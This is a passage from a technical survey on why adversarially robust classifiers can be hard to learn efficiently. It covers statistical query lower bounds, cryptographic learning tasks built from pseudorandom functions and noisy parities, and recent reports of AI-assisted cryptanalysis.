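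Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the existence result to almost every type of unit in use. They also showed that, unless P equals NP, no efficient general method can construct such networks. Such a method could turn any given function into a network whose intervals are nearly exact, and a single pass through that network would then give the function's range, which is NP-hard to compute. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) similarly describes translating arbitrary networks into a form that interval analysis can handle as NP-hard. A developer who trains a network from scratch does not face that problem, because the network need not reproduce an arbitrary function. Training with interval bounds has produced provably robust networks, although progress had stalled by 2021.

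## Proofs that learning from averages misses some robust classifiers

NP-hardness results concern the worst inputs an algorithm could face, so we can infer little from them about gradient descent on random data. But gradient descent learns about its data mostly through averages, and learners of this kind can be proved to miss some robust classifiers without relying on any unproved assumption.

### What a learner can find out from averages

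Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s as a way to design algorithms that tolerate noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual definition. The learner picks a function $q(x,y)$ of an input and its label, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives a number $r$ that satisfies

$$\bigl|\,r - \mathbb{E}[q(x,y)]\,\bigr| \leq \tau.$$

For example, $q$ might be 1 if the first pixel is bright and the label is "cat", and 0 otherwise. The learner can choose each query based on earlier answers, but it never sees an example. The error in each answer can be anything up to the tolerance $\tau$, including whatever would mislead the learner most. A query can take any amount of computation, so a lower bound on the number of queries holds even for learners that can compute any function instantly.

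A learner with real data can answer its own queries to within a tolerance $\tau$ by averaging over about $1/\tau^2$ examples, or about 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01.

Gradient descent on large batches fits this description. At each step, it estimates for every weight how the average error would change if that weight rose slightly. On a single example, that change is a function of the input and the label, so its average is a statistical query. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that training a network with $p$ weights for $T$ steps makes $Tp$ queries. A million weights and 100,000 steps make $10^{11}$ queries. Adversarial training also fits, because the error on the most damaging perturbation of an example is still a function of that example, and the statistical query model allows it as a query however hard it is to compute.

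### The theorem

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a collection of classification tasks in $d$ dimensions. In each task, a linear classifier makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, and standard methods find it in polynomial time. On the order of $d$ examples are enough to identify a classifier that withstands perturbations up to a size $M$, which can be any constant. But to learn a classifier that withstands even much smaller perturbations, an SQ algorithm needs at least $2^{d^{c}}$ queries, for some constant $c>0$.

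This last part holds even if every answer is accurate to within $2^{-d^{c'}}$, for a smaller constant $c'$. No learner with a polynomial number of examples could estimate averages that precisely, so the theorem rules out success even when the learner gets far more precise averages than training would provide. The learner cannot achieve robust accuracy even slightly better than chance.

### Building the hard task

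The construction starts with single numbers. Let class A consist of the numbers $-1$ and $1$, each with probability $\tfrac12$. Let class B consist of $0$ with probability $\tfrac23$ and $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability $\tfrac16$ each. Anyone who sees one number knows its class. But the first three moments, which are the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, are 0, 1 and 0 in both classes and in the standard Gaussian. The classes first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for class A and 3 for class B and the Gaussian.

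The same trick works for any number of moments. The values in the example are the roots of two consecutive Hermite polynomials. With suitable probabilities, the roots of the $m$-th polynomial match the first $2m-1$ moments of the Gaussian. The roots of one polynomial are at least on the order of $1/\sqrt m$ away from those of the next, so the two classes remain distinct. Bubeck and colleagues then add Gaussian noise, which turns each value into a stripe about $1/m$ wide. The noise leaves the matched moments unchanged, and only an exponentially small share of each class falls outside its own stripes.

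The next step uses a 2017 method from Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart for hiding one direction, chosen at random in $d$-dimensional space. Each input's position along that direction comes from a striped distribution, and its perpendicular components come from a Gaussian. Each class then looks like a stack of thin parallel sheets, and the sheets of the two classes alternate. This makes the classes hard to tell apart, but the gap between sheets is only $1/\sqrt m$, so an adversary can easily push an input across it.

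Bubeck and colleagues widened the gap by hiding $k$ perpendicular directions, which span a random $k$-dimensional subspace. An input of class A has a class A position along each direction. Nearly always, at least 90% of these positions lie well inside the stripes of the correct class. To turn such an input into a typical member of the other class, an adversary has to move at least 80% of the positions by about $1/\sqrt m$ each, for a total distance on the order of $\sqrt{k/m}$. Someone who knows the subspace can therefore classify robustly by checking which class's stripes contain most of the positions.

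The proof works only if $k$ is not much larger than $m$, so the distance grows very slowly with the dimension $d$, at best close to $\sqrt{\log d}$. With a million dimensions, $\sqrt{\ln d}$ is about 3.7, while a typical input has length 1,000. Bubeck and colleagues left open whether a task that is intractable to learn robustly could still have a classifier that withstands much larger perturbations.

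In the construction so far, even ordinary accuracy is hard to learn. The last step adds one coordinate that reveals the class, since it equals 0 in one class and a small number $\rho$ in the other. A linear classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs. But an adversary who can move an input by more than $\rho$ can overwrite the coordinate, so a robust learner has to use the hidden subspace. Prach and Lampert's tiny last coordinate serves the same purpose, but here a short robust classifier exists, though it is hard to find.

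### Why a guess at the subspace reveals nothing

Suppose there is one hidden direction in 10,000 dimensions, and the stripes match a Gaussian's first 19 moments. A learner can guess a direction at random and query the distribution of inputs along it. The cosine of the angle between the guessed and hidden directions is typically about 0.01, so an input's position along the guessed direction is 0.01 times its position along the hidden one, plus a much larger amount of Gaussian noise. The first 19 moments along the guessed direction are exactly Gaussian. The 20th differs from a Gaussian's, but the difference is only $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, times what it is along the hidden direction. Detecting something that small takes on the order of $10^{80}$ examples.

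A wrong guess is therefore no help in choosing where to look next. Lucky guesses are also too rare to wait for, since a random direction has a cosine of 0.5 or more with the hidden one less than once in $10^{600}$ attempts. Measuring all the 20th moments together would reveal the direction, but Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) report in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* that this method needs roughly $d^{20}$ examples, which is again $10^{80}$. They describe it as essentially the best known efficient approach to the general problem when the number of matched moments is fixed. In the construction of Bubeck and colleagues, the number of matched moments grows as a power of $d$, so the number of examples needed is no longer polynomial in $d$.

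To limit how many directions a single query can test, the proof uses a collection $\mathcal U$ of $2^{d^{c}}$ candidate subspaces, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. Each candidate has a function that measures how far its distribution departs from the Gaussian at every point. A query can detect the candidate only if it correlates with this function by more than $\tau$. If the functions had unit size and no correlation with one another, a query could do this for at most $1/\tau^2$ of them, just as an arrow of length 1 cannot point far along many perpendicular axes at once. With a tolerance of $\tau = 2^{-100}$, one query would test at most $2^{200}$ candidates, so a learner facing $2^{1000}$ candidates would need about $2^{800}$ queries.

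The real functions are larger than that and slightly correlated. Matching $m$ moments keeps the correlation between two candidates below $m^{O(k)}d^{-\Omega(m)}$, where $O$ and $\Omega$ hide constant factors, and the number of queries needed becomes roughly

$$\frac{|\mathcal U|\,\bigl(\tau^2 - m^{O(k)}d^{-\Omega(m)}\bigr)}{m^{O(k)}}.$$

If the learner makes far fewer queries than this, the Gaussian average can serve as the answer to every query, for both classes, without exceeding the permitted error. The learner can then distinguish the classes only by the coordinate that the adversary can overwrite.

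The technique has held up well. Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, removed a technical condition and proved nearly optimal bounds from moment matching alone. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) still relied on the method in November 2026. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) adds evidence from outside the SQ model. It proves that sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family based on convex optimisation, cannot rule out a hidden direction without far more examples than are needed to identify one.

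### Algorithms that look at individual examples

The theorem does not cover algorithms that use examples one by one, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. Bubeck and colleagues expected nearest-neighbour classification to fail on their task because a new input's distances to the examples of the two classes have almost the same distribution. They expected every other efficient algorithm to fail too, partly because the known exceptions to SQ hardness, such as clean parity, involved finite number systems, whereas their task uses real numbers.

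That reason is weaker now, because lattice reduction solves several problems involving real numbers on which learning from averages fails. Its main tool is the LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982. The algorithm finds short vectors among all the whole-number combinations of a given set of vectors.

Diakonikolas and Kane's 2021 paper shows how LLL can find a hidden direction $v$. Suppose the position of each example $x_i$ along $v$ is exactly a whole number $n_i$. Any $d+1$ examples in $d$ dimensions satisfy a linear relation $\sum_i c_i x_i = 0$, and the learner can compute its coefficients. The unknown positions satisfy the same relation, $\sum_i c_i n_i = 0$. Very few sets of small whole numbers do, and LLL finds the right one. The equations $v\cdot x_i = n_i$ then give $v$. With $2d$ examples, a fuller version works when each position is one of a limited number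 of known values, such as the roots of a Hermite polynomial. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) reports solving three noiseless problems from only $d+1$ examples, some of which had lower bounds against sum-of-squares algorithms.

Lattice reduction would therefore find a single hidden direction if Bubeck and colleagues had not added noise to the stripes. With the noise, the known methods don't work, because they require exponentially thin stripes, with widths on the order of $2^{-d}$ or less, which is about $10^{-301}$ in 1,000 dimensions. The stripes in the hard task are about $1/m$ wide, or one hundredth for $m=100$.

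Two papers give evidence that the noisy problem is hard for every algorithm. In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) proved that an efficient algorithm for a version with evenly spaced stripes would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. They extended the result to several hidden directions and presented it as an answer to the question Bubeck and colleagues had left open. Strictly, it concerns a closely related problem, since Hermite roots are not evenly spaced. In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) replaced the quantum argument with a classical one based on standard learning with errors, so the conclusion no longer depends on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers.

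Noise does not always defeat algebraic shortcuts, however. Many theorists judged a problem's hardness by whether low-degree polynomials of the data, a close relative of statistical queries, could detect a pattern. A well-known conjecture held that if they could not, and the problem was noisy and symmetric enough, no efficient algorithm could. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved it with a family of random networks. Any small set of links in such a network looks exactly like coin tosses, yet a fast test recognises the network even after noise replaces a small constant fraction of the links. The test multiplies small groups of entries in a table of links and checks whether the resulting columns are linearly independent. In these networks the columns are dependent, and enough of them escape the noise for the test to detect the dependence.

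*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives a similar algorithm for certain systems of noisy linear equations. Both algorithms exploit error-correcting codes that the problems' designers built into them. Bubeck and colleagues' task contains no such code, so neither algorithm applies to it. But an SQ lower bound is weaker evidence that other algorithms will also fail than it seemed in 2018.

### Gradient descent on small batches

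Gradient descent can fall outside the SQ model if its batches are small. With one example per batch, every update depends on an individual example. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that this kind of training can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it starts from a specially designed network.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended this to larger batches and showed that the limit depends on rounding. Let $b$ be the batch size and $\rho$ the precision of the gradients, which are scaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$. If $b < 1/(8\rho)$, gradient descent can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples. If $b$ is larger than a constant times $\log(Tp/\delta)/\rho^2$, gradient descent can do no more than an SQ algorithm, apart from an extra error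 of at most $\delta$.

The first result works because a precise average over a small batch gives exact counts. In a batch of four, the share of examples whose first bit is 1 must be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the learner can identify the true value from any estimate with an error below 0.125. The learner can then choose a first bit at random in proportion to the counts, draw a new batch, and query the second bit among examples that start with the chosen bit. It continues until exactly one example in a batch matches the bits chosen so far. The averages for the remaining bits then give the rest of that example. The learner can repeat this to collect a whole training set.

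As a rough example, with a precision of 8 bits, a billion weights, 100,000 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, training can exceed the SQ limits if batches have fewer than 32 examples, but not if they have more than about 2.4 million times an unspecified constant. Many common batch sizes fall between these bounds, where neither theorem applies.

This exception has limited practical importance because the starting network's weights must already encode the algorithm it will imitate. The gradients only supply that algorithm with data. Networks that start from random weights don't encode such an algorithm. Even with this method, gradient descent can't do better than the best efficient algorithm, so it could solve the task of Bubeck and colleagues only if some efficient algorithm can.

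Many lower bounds are weaker because they cover only correlational queries, which return the average of the label multiplied by some function of the input. The gradient of the squared error has essentially this form, but *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that gradient descent can avoid these bounds by reusing batches. This doesn't affect Bubeck and colleagues' theorem, which covers queries of every form.

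The SQ model still differs from ordinary training. An SQ lower bound allows worst-case errors in the answers, whereas the errors in a real gradient come from the random choice of examples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, describe this gap in detail and list problems, including some forms of matrix and tensor estimation, on which SQ arguments are too pessimistic about gradient descent.

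Barzilai and Shamir therefore analysed plain gradient descent directly, with one example per step and no added errors. The network has two layers and random starting weights, the inputs are Gaussian, and the target is $\sin(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$. The target rises and falls along a hidden direction, much like the stripes in the hard task. When the weights are not aligned with $u$, the average gradient is exponentially small, so random variation between examples outweighs it and the weights drift randomly without aligning with $u$. With high probability, the error stays almost exactly at its starting value for at least $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps. Non-gradient methods can learn the same function efficiently.

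This result supports the SQ prediction for a standard network, but it does not cover robust learning or the exact task of Bubeck and colleagues. The guarantee is also weak in moderate dimensions. The formula guarantees failure for about $10^{43}$ steps in a million dimensions, but for only about 22,000 steps when $d = 1{,}000$, and the theorem may not apply at that size.

For large batches, the barrier has been proven only on a distribution that researchers designed to have one. They called extending the result to natural data the most important open question. Photographs do not fit the construction exactly. In the hard task, an SQ learner can barely beat chance against an adversary, but Schmidt and colleagues' network reached 47% accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Averages evidently reveal some robust features of real images, so a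 barrier of this kind could at most explain the robustness that is still missing.

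## Tasks built from cryptography, and what they imply for natural tasks

A lower bound for statistical queries doesn't rule out other efficient algorithms for learning the robust classifier. To rule out every efficient algorithm, theorists build learning tasks from cryptography. Cryptographers design ciphers so that anyone with a short key can read the messages and nobody else can do so in feasible time. In these tasks, the robust classifier corresponds to the key. It is short and fast to run, and the data are enough to identify it, but finding it would require breaking the cipher. All such proofs assume that some problem is intractable, which nobody can yet prove.

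### The tools

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying large primes is the usual example. A computer can multiply two 1,000-bit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. The minimal assumption of cryptography is that one-way functions exist.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. A pseudorandom function is a family of functions $F_k$, one for each secret key $k$. Anyone who has the key can compute $F_k$ quickly. Someone without it cannot distinguish $F_k$ from a function whose every value is a coin toss, even after seeing its values at as many inputs as they have time to check. Theorists can build both from any one-way function.

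An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some bits have changed. The simplest code repeats every bit three times and takes a majority vote, but an adversary can defeat it by flipping two copies of the same bit. Better codes spread each bit of the message over the whole codeword. Some can efficiently correct errors in almost a quarter of the bits, wherever the errors fall, with codewords only a constant factor longer than the message.

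A trapdoor is secret information that makes an otherwise intractable problem easy. The prime factors of a large number are a trapdoor for several problems about that number.

### A generator with a trapdoor

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave the first cryptographic construction. The task is to distinguish random strings from a pseudorandom generator's outputs. Suppose the generator stretches 500 bits into 1,000. It has at most $2^{500}$ outputs, and there are at most $2^{469}$ ways to flip up to 100 bits of a string, so at most $2^{969}$ strings, or one in two billion, lie within 100 flips of an output. A random string is therefore almost certainly more than 100 flips from every output, so checking whether a string is within 50 flips of an output still classifies it correctly after an adversary flips any 50 bits.

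No efficient algorithm can apply this rule to an ordinary generator, because doing so would distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. The construction therefore uses the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which has a trapdoor. In the form Degwekar and colleagues describe, $N$ is the product of two large primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The generator starts from a square modulo $N$ (the remainder of a square number after division by $N$), squares it repeatedly, and outputs one bit of each result, such as whether it is odd. It also outputs the last result in full.

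With $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$ and a starting value of 4, repeated squaring modulo $N$ gives 16, 25 and 9. The output is 0 (16 is even), 1 (25 is odd) and then 9. Modulo such an $N$, a square has exactly one square root that is itself a square, and anyone who knows the factors can compute it. They can recover 25 and then 16 from 9, and check that the parities match the output bits. A long random string would almost never pass this check. Without the factors, the output looks random under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo $N$ from certain non-squares. As in the statistical query task, an extra coordinate reveals the label, so ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve. The number of examples needed for robustness is only on the order of the number of bits in the key.

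Bubeck and colleagues claimed that the factors give an efficient classifier that withstands changes to a constant share of the input. Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows how to build one. The check starts from the last number, so if an adversary flips one bit of it, the holder of the factors computes the history of a different number. The known remedy is to try undoing every possible set of changes. For an input of 10,000 bits, there are about 50 million ways to change two bits, which is manageable, but about $10^{33}$ ways to change ten. The method is therefore efficient only for a constant number of changes. It is a long-standing open question in number theory whether the factors help even when the adversary only deletes the last number.

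### A task from pseudorandom functions

Degwekar and colleagues repaired the construction with an error-correcting code, and also replaced the generator with a pseudorandom function, so that the proof needs only one-way functions. A key $k$, chosen at random, defines the task. Each input starts with a random string $x$ of $n-1$ bits, and the two classes are

$$D_0:\ (0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,F_k(x))), \qquad D_1:\ (1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,1-F_k(x))).$$

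For example, if $x$ is 0110 and $F_k(x)$ is 1, the class 0 input is a 0 followed by the codeword for 01101, and the class 1 input is a 1 followed by the codeword for 01100. The codeword has $m$ bits, where $m$ is a constant multiple of $n$, and the code corrects up to $m/8$ changes.

Without an adversary the task is trivial, since the first bit is the label. A learner needs only a few examples to notice this.

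Someone who holds the key can classify robustly. They ignore the first bit and decode the rest, which gives the original message $(x,c)$ as long as the adversary has changed at most an eighth of the bits. They then compute $F_k(x)$ and answer 0 if it equals $c$ and 1 if it does not. The classifier is efficient and makes no mistakes.

The data are also enough to identify such a classifier. There are $2^{256}$ possible 256-bit keys, so by the counting argument for ordinary learning, about 18,000 examples rule out every key that gives the wrong value on more than 1% of strings. But a learner that searched for one of the remaining keys might have to try all $2^{256}$.

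The adversary can defeat every efficient learner just by setting the first bit to 0 on every input. Suppose one of these learners still produced classifiers that were right on 60% of these inputs. We could then use it to recognise the pseudorandom function. Given access to an unknown function $G$, which is either $F_k$ or a table of coin tosses, we would proceed as follows.

1. Pick random strings $x$, ask for $G(x)$, and build training examples of both classes with $G$ in place of $F_k$.
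2. Run the learner on them.
3. Pick a fresh $x$ and a random class, build the input, set its first bit to 0, and see whether the learned classifier names the right class.

If $G$ is $F_k$, the classifier is right 60% of the time. If $G$ is a table of coin tosses, the classifier is right half the time, because the value of $G$ at a fresh $x$ is independent of everything the learner has seen. With a million examples and 127-bit strings, the chance that $x$ has already appeared is below $10^{-31}$. Repeating the test would quickly distinguish the two cases, contradicting the definition of a pseudorandom function. The same argument works for any advantage over chance that does not shrink faster than every inverse polynomial.

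With codewords of 8,000 bits, the holder of the key can withstand changes to any 1,000 bits, while no efficient learner can withstand one particular single-bit change. Degwekar and colleagues sketch a version in which the key holder can withstand changes to nearly half the bits.

As the paper acknowledges, this task is hard because of $F_k$ itself, not the perturbation. Without the label bit, no efficient learner could predict $F_k$ even from untampered inputs, and the label bit hides this difficulty until the adversary erases it. The construction therefore models one kind of failure, in which training relies on a cue that is easy to learn and easy to destroy, and the more durable rule is out of reach.

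### A task from noisy parities

In a second construction, based on learning parity with noise (LPN), the perturbation itself causes the difficulty. Inputs are strings of $8n$ bits, and $2n$ parity checks define the task. Each check is a set of positions, and a string passes if it has an even number of 1s at those positions. Class 0 consists of the strings that pass every check, and class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can work out all the checks by Gaussian elimination from slightly more than $6n$ unperturbed examples of class 0. It can then classify unperturbed inputs perfectly and generate new ones, which no efficient learner can do in the pseudorandom-function task.

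These checks are useless on perturbed inputs, because a typical one covers about half of all positions and a few random flips make its result essentially random. Robust classification requires sparse checks, and the designer hides $n$ of them. Each check is a row of 0s and 1s. The designer draws a table $A$ of $n$ random rows and a table $E$ of $n$ sparse rows, each with $t$ ones, where $t$ is odd and about $\sqrt n/3$. The published checks are the rows of $A$ and of $SA+E$, where $S$ is a random table. Multiplying by $S$ produces random combinations of the rows of $A$, and one of these is added to each sparse row. A string that passes all the published checks also passes the sparse ones, because the contribution of $A$ cancels.

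The table $E$ is the trapdoor. Almost certainly, each position appears in at most $t$ sparse checks, so an adversary who flips $\sqrt n$ bits of a class 0 input can make at most a third of the sparse checks fail. For class 1, flipping every bit changes the result of every sparse check, because each covers an odd number of positions, so at least two thirds still fail whichever $\sqrt n$ bits the adversary flips. When $n$ is one million, $t$ is 331, so after any 1,000 flips at most 331,000 sparse checks fail for class 0 and at least 669,000 fail for class 1.

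Learners without $E$ fail even if the adversary only flips $t$ random bits. By the LPN assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the disguised rows $SA+E$ from random ones. All the published rows can therefore be treated as random, and a second use of the assumption shows that a class 0 string with $t$ random flips looks like a random string. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so the two classes look alike. This is true even if the learner has the complete list of published checks, so more unperturbed data would not help. The proof is the same as the security proof of Alekhnovich's 2003 public-key encryption scheme.

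The inputs in this example are eight million bits long because the noise is so light. A learner can guess two million positions where some sparse row has no ones, and then solve for that row. When $n$ is one million, a guess succeeds with probability about $(3/4)^{331}$, or $2^{-137}$. When $n$ is 10,000, about one guess in 7,500 succeeds, so the task would be easy in practice.

This task needs a stronger and more specific assumption than the pseudorandom-function task, and its efficient robust classifier tolerates far fewer changes (1,000 of eight million bits, compared with an eighth of the bits). Its noise rate, on the order of $1/\sqrt n$, is also much lower than the constant rates at which LPN is hardest. Degwekar and colleagues consider it the more natural task because people studied the recognition of noisy codewords long before anyone asked about robust classifiers, though they call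 that judgement subjective. They also give a parallel construction from learning with errors, which uses arithmetic modulo a larger number than LPN does.

### Tasks with no efficient robust classifier

The same recipe without a key gives a task in World 2, where robust classifiers exist but all take too long to run. Degwekar and colleagues replace $F_k$ with a fixed function $g$ that no efficient program can compute noticeably better than guessing. Proving that such functions exist requires no cryptographic assumption, because there are far more functions than short programs. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the input and compute $g$, but no efficient classifier does better than chance once the adversary erases the label bit.

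Nobody can efficiently generate examples of this task either, since that requires $g$. A one-way function solves this problem if it is also a permutation, meaning that it only rearranges the possible strings. Let $f$ be such a function and let $b(z)$ be a bit that is easy to compute from $z$ but hard to guess from $f(z)$. Whoever makes the data can easily pick $z$ first and encode $f(z)$ together with $b(z)$ or its opposite. A classifier sees $f(z)$ but not $z$, so it would have to guess $b(z)$. The LPN task also moves to World 2 if the adversary may flip a constant share of the bits, but that version rests on the further conjecture that no trapdoor of manageable size helps at such noise levels, however much computation goes into preparing it.

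### How the assumptions fared in 2026

These tasks are only as hard as the problems behind them, and AI systems attacked several of those problems in 2026. One was factoring, which matters for the trapdoor generator. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found two ways to reduce the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a factoring-based encryption system, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computing capacity, not by finding a new algorithm.

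The rumours in that headline concerned a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported on 30 November that the agency was reviewing the claim and that no AI company had confirmed it. One likely source of the rumour was a set of papers from Google. According to a cryptocurrency executive quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the papers only proved the running time of the best existing method without relying on unproven assumptions. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, called the claims about RSA false.

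Anthropic's lattice papers, published on 30 November, describe a quantum attack on structured versions of the learning-with-errors problem. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial, but Martin reports that using it against even the weakest settings of current encryption standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. Degwekar and colleagues' learning-with-errors task uses random tables without that structure. For unstructured problems, CIRG records no new attack and considers Anthropic's other findings meaningful evidence that they are secure. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, describes an attack on some structured versions that ChatGPT derived and that runs on ordinary computers. It depends on a theorem from other recent preprints, is not polynomial, and becomes faster than older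 attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI stated jointly that their researchers had found further weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, and that these had prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) found no public record, as of that date, of a practical break of any encryption in use. Until the companies publish details, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any assumption these learning tasks rely on.

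The pseudorandom-function task is the least vulnerable to new algorithms. The trapdoor-generator task would no longer be hard if someone found a fast factoring algorithm, and the same is true of the LPN task if someone found a fast algorithm for learning parities with light noise. But the pseudorandom-function task stays hard as long as any one-way function exists, and many candidate one-way functions don't depend on factoring, lattices or parities.

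A cryptographic construction can be flawed even when the assumption behind it holds. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published constructions, and in every case the flaw was in the construction, not the assumption. Similarly, the trapdoor-generator task relied on a sound assumption, but the promised efficient classifier did not follow from it.

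### From a gap back to cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that one-way functions exist if some task meets two conditions. The task must have a robust classifier that is right on at least 90% of inputs in each class under any allowed perturbation. There must also be a single efficient adversary that can perturb inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier is right on more than 60% of them.

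The proof compares the two classes after the adversary has perturbed both. The robust classifier assigns at least 90% of one perturbed class to that class, but at most 10% of the other, so the two distributions are very different. Yet no efficient algorithm can reliably tell them apart, because such an algorithm would be a successful learner. By a standard theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function if an efficient program can sample from them.

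The rough argument uses a program that takes random bits, uses them to choose a task, draw training examples and pick a class by coin toss, and outputs the training examples with one perturbed input from that class. The program is easy to run. If someone could efficiently invert it, by finding random bits that would have produced a given output, those bits would include the coin toss. Because the perturbed classes barely overlap, the recovered coin toss would usually give the perturbed input's correct class. By assumption, nobody can classify perturbed inputs efficiently, so the program must be hard to invert.

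Some gaps would give a weak form of public-key encryption. If a learner can generate fresh unperturbed examples, as in the LPN task, it can encrypt a bit by drawing an example from the corresponding class and letting the adversary perturb it, and the robust classifier can then decrypt the bit. But someone would have to create the task and its robust classifier together, which may be impossible for a natural task.

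Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result because we get either efficient robust learning or new cryptography. They would find it very surprising if natural tasks such as classifying images produced one-way functions. They therefore suggest, as a possible optimistic reading, that natural tasks lie in World 5, meaning that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to train one also exists but nobody has found it yet.

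It seems unlikely that a pattern in photographs of animals would be hidden from every efficient algorithm by accident, since the eight broken constructions show that this is difficult to achieve even on purpose. Human vision is also some evidence that natural tasks differ from cryptographic ones. Evolution and experience produced a fairly robust classifier for photographs, but neither could have found a random 256-bit key.

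But the theorem supports the optimistic reading less than it may seem to. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a proof that a gap implies them isn't evidence against the gap. The optimistic reading depends entirely on the intuition that such a gap would be a strange source of one-way functions.

The theorem also relies on a strong definition of hardness. The definition covers only universal adversaries, which use one method of perturbation against every learner. The usual attacks on image classifiers instead compute each perturbation from the classifier they target. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether a gap of this weaker kind implies one-way functions. They can show only that for any time limit $T$, one adversary defeats all classifiers that run within $T$, but that adversary's running time grows with $T$, which makes it too slow for the proof. So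 even if photographs contain no cryptography, training might still fail to produce image classifiers that withstand attacks tailored to them.

The optimistic reading also implies only that training takes polynomial time, which may still be too slow to be practical. If robust training on images took a million times as much computation as ordinary training, the task would belong to World 5 and would not yield a one-way function, but no company could afford to train the classifier.

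### Gaps that come from limited data

The converse theorem allows the learner any polynomial number of examples. When the learner has fewer, a computational gap can follow from a weaker assumption. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) proved this for ordinary accuracy, assuming only that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

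Their simplest family of classifiers has one member for each logical formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables. An input is a pair $(\psi, i)$ of a formula and a position. If $\psi$ is the secret formula $\varphi$ and $\varphi$ has a solution (an assignment that makes it true), the label is bit $i$ of an encoding of that solution. Otherwise, the label is 0. The VC dimension is 1 because two inputs with different formulas never both have the label 1, and the labels of two inputs with the same formula are either both 0 or the corresponding bits of the encoded solution.

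A few examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time, because the first example labeled 1 reveals $\varphi$ and the learner can then search for the solution. With on the order of $n$ examples, an efficient learner also succeeds, because the labels reveal most of the encoded solution.

We could use an efficient learner that needed only a few examples to decide whether formulas have solutions. To test a formula $\varphi$, we make up $s$ training inputs of the form $(\varphi, i)$ and run the learner once for each of their $2^s$ possible labellings. After each run, we read off the learned classifier's labels at every position, decode them, and check whether the result solves $\varphi$. If a solution exists, one of the labellings is correct, and the classifier learned from it makes few enough errors for the code to correct. With 20 examples this takes about a million runs. If $s$ grows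 only like $\log n$, the number of runs is polynomial, which contradicts the assumption.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the learner still needs exponential time even with a small constant times $n$ examples. This claim assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. It is false for 3-SAT formulas, because a learner can read the formula from one example and solve it in subexponential time. The result for about $\log n$ examples is unaffected.

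Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that standard methods are very unlikely to derive the hardness of learning from NP-hardness alone. Blanc and colleagues avoid this barrier because their method guesses the labels, which is feasible only when there are few labels. Such gaps therefore disappear as the data grow, whereas no feasible amount of data helps in the pseudorandom-function task.

The paper concerns ordinary accuracy, but Degwekar and colleagues' recipe would turn its family into a robustness gap. The recipe encodes each input with an error-correcting code and puts the label in front. A learner that remained accurate after an adversary erased the label would have learned the original classifier, so the paper's proof would still apply.

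This weakens the optimistic reading in one respect. Real training sets are finite, and even in a task without cryptography, a robust classifier may be hard to find from the available data when it would be easy to find from more. But the hard family is no more natural than a pseudorandom function, because its labels give the solutions to logical puzzles. The result removes an argument that natural tasks must be easy to learn, but it doesn't show that any particular natural task is hard.

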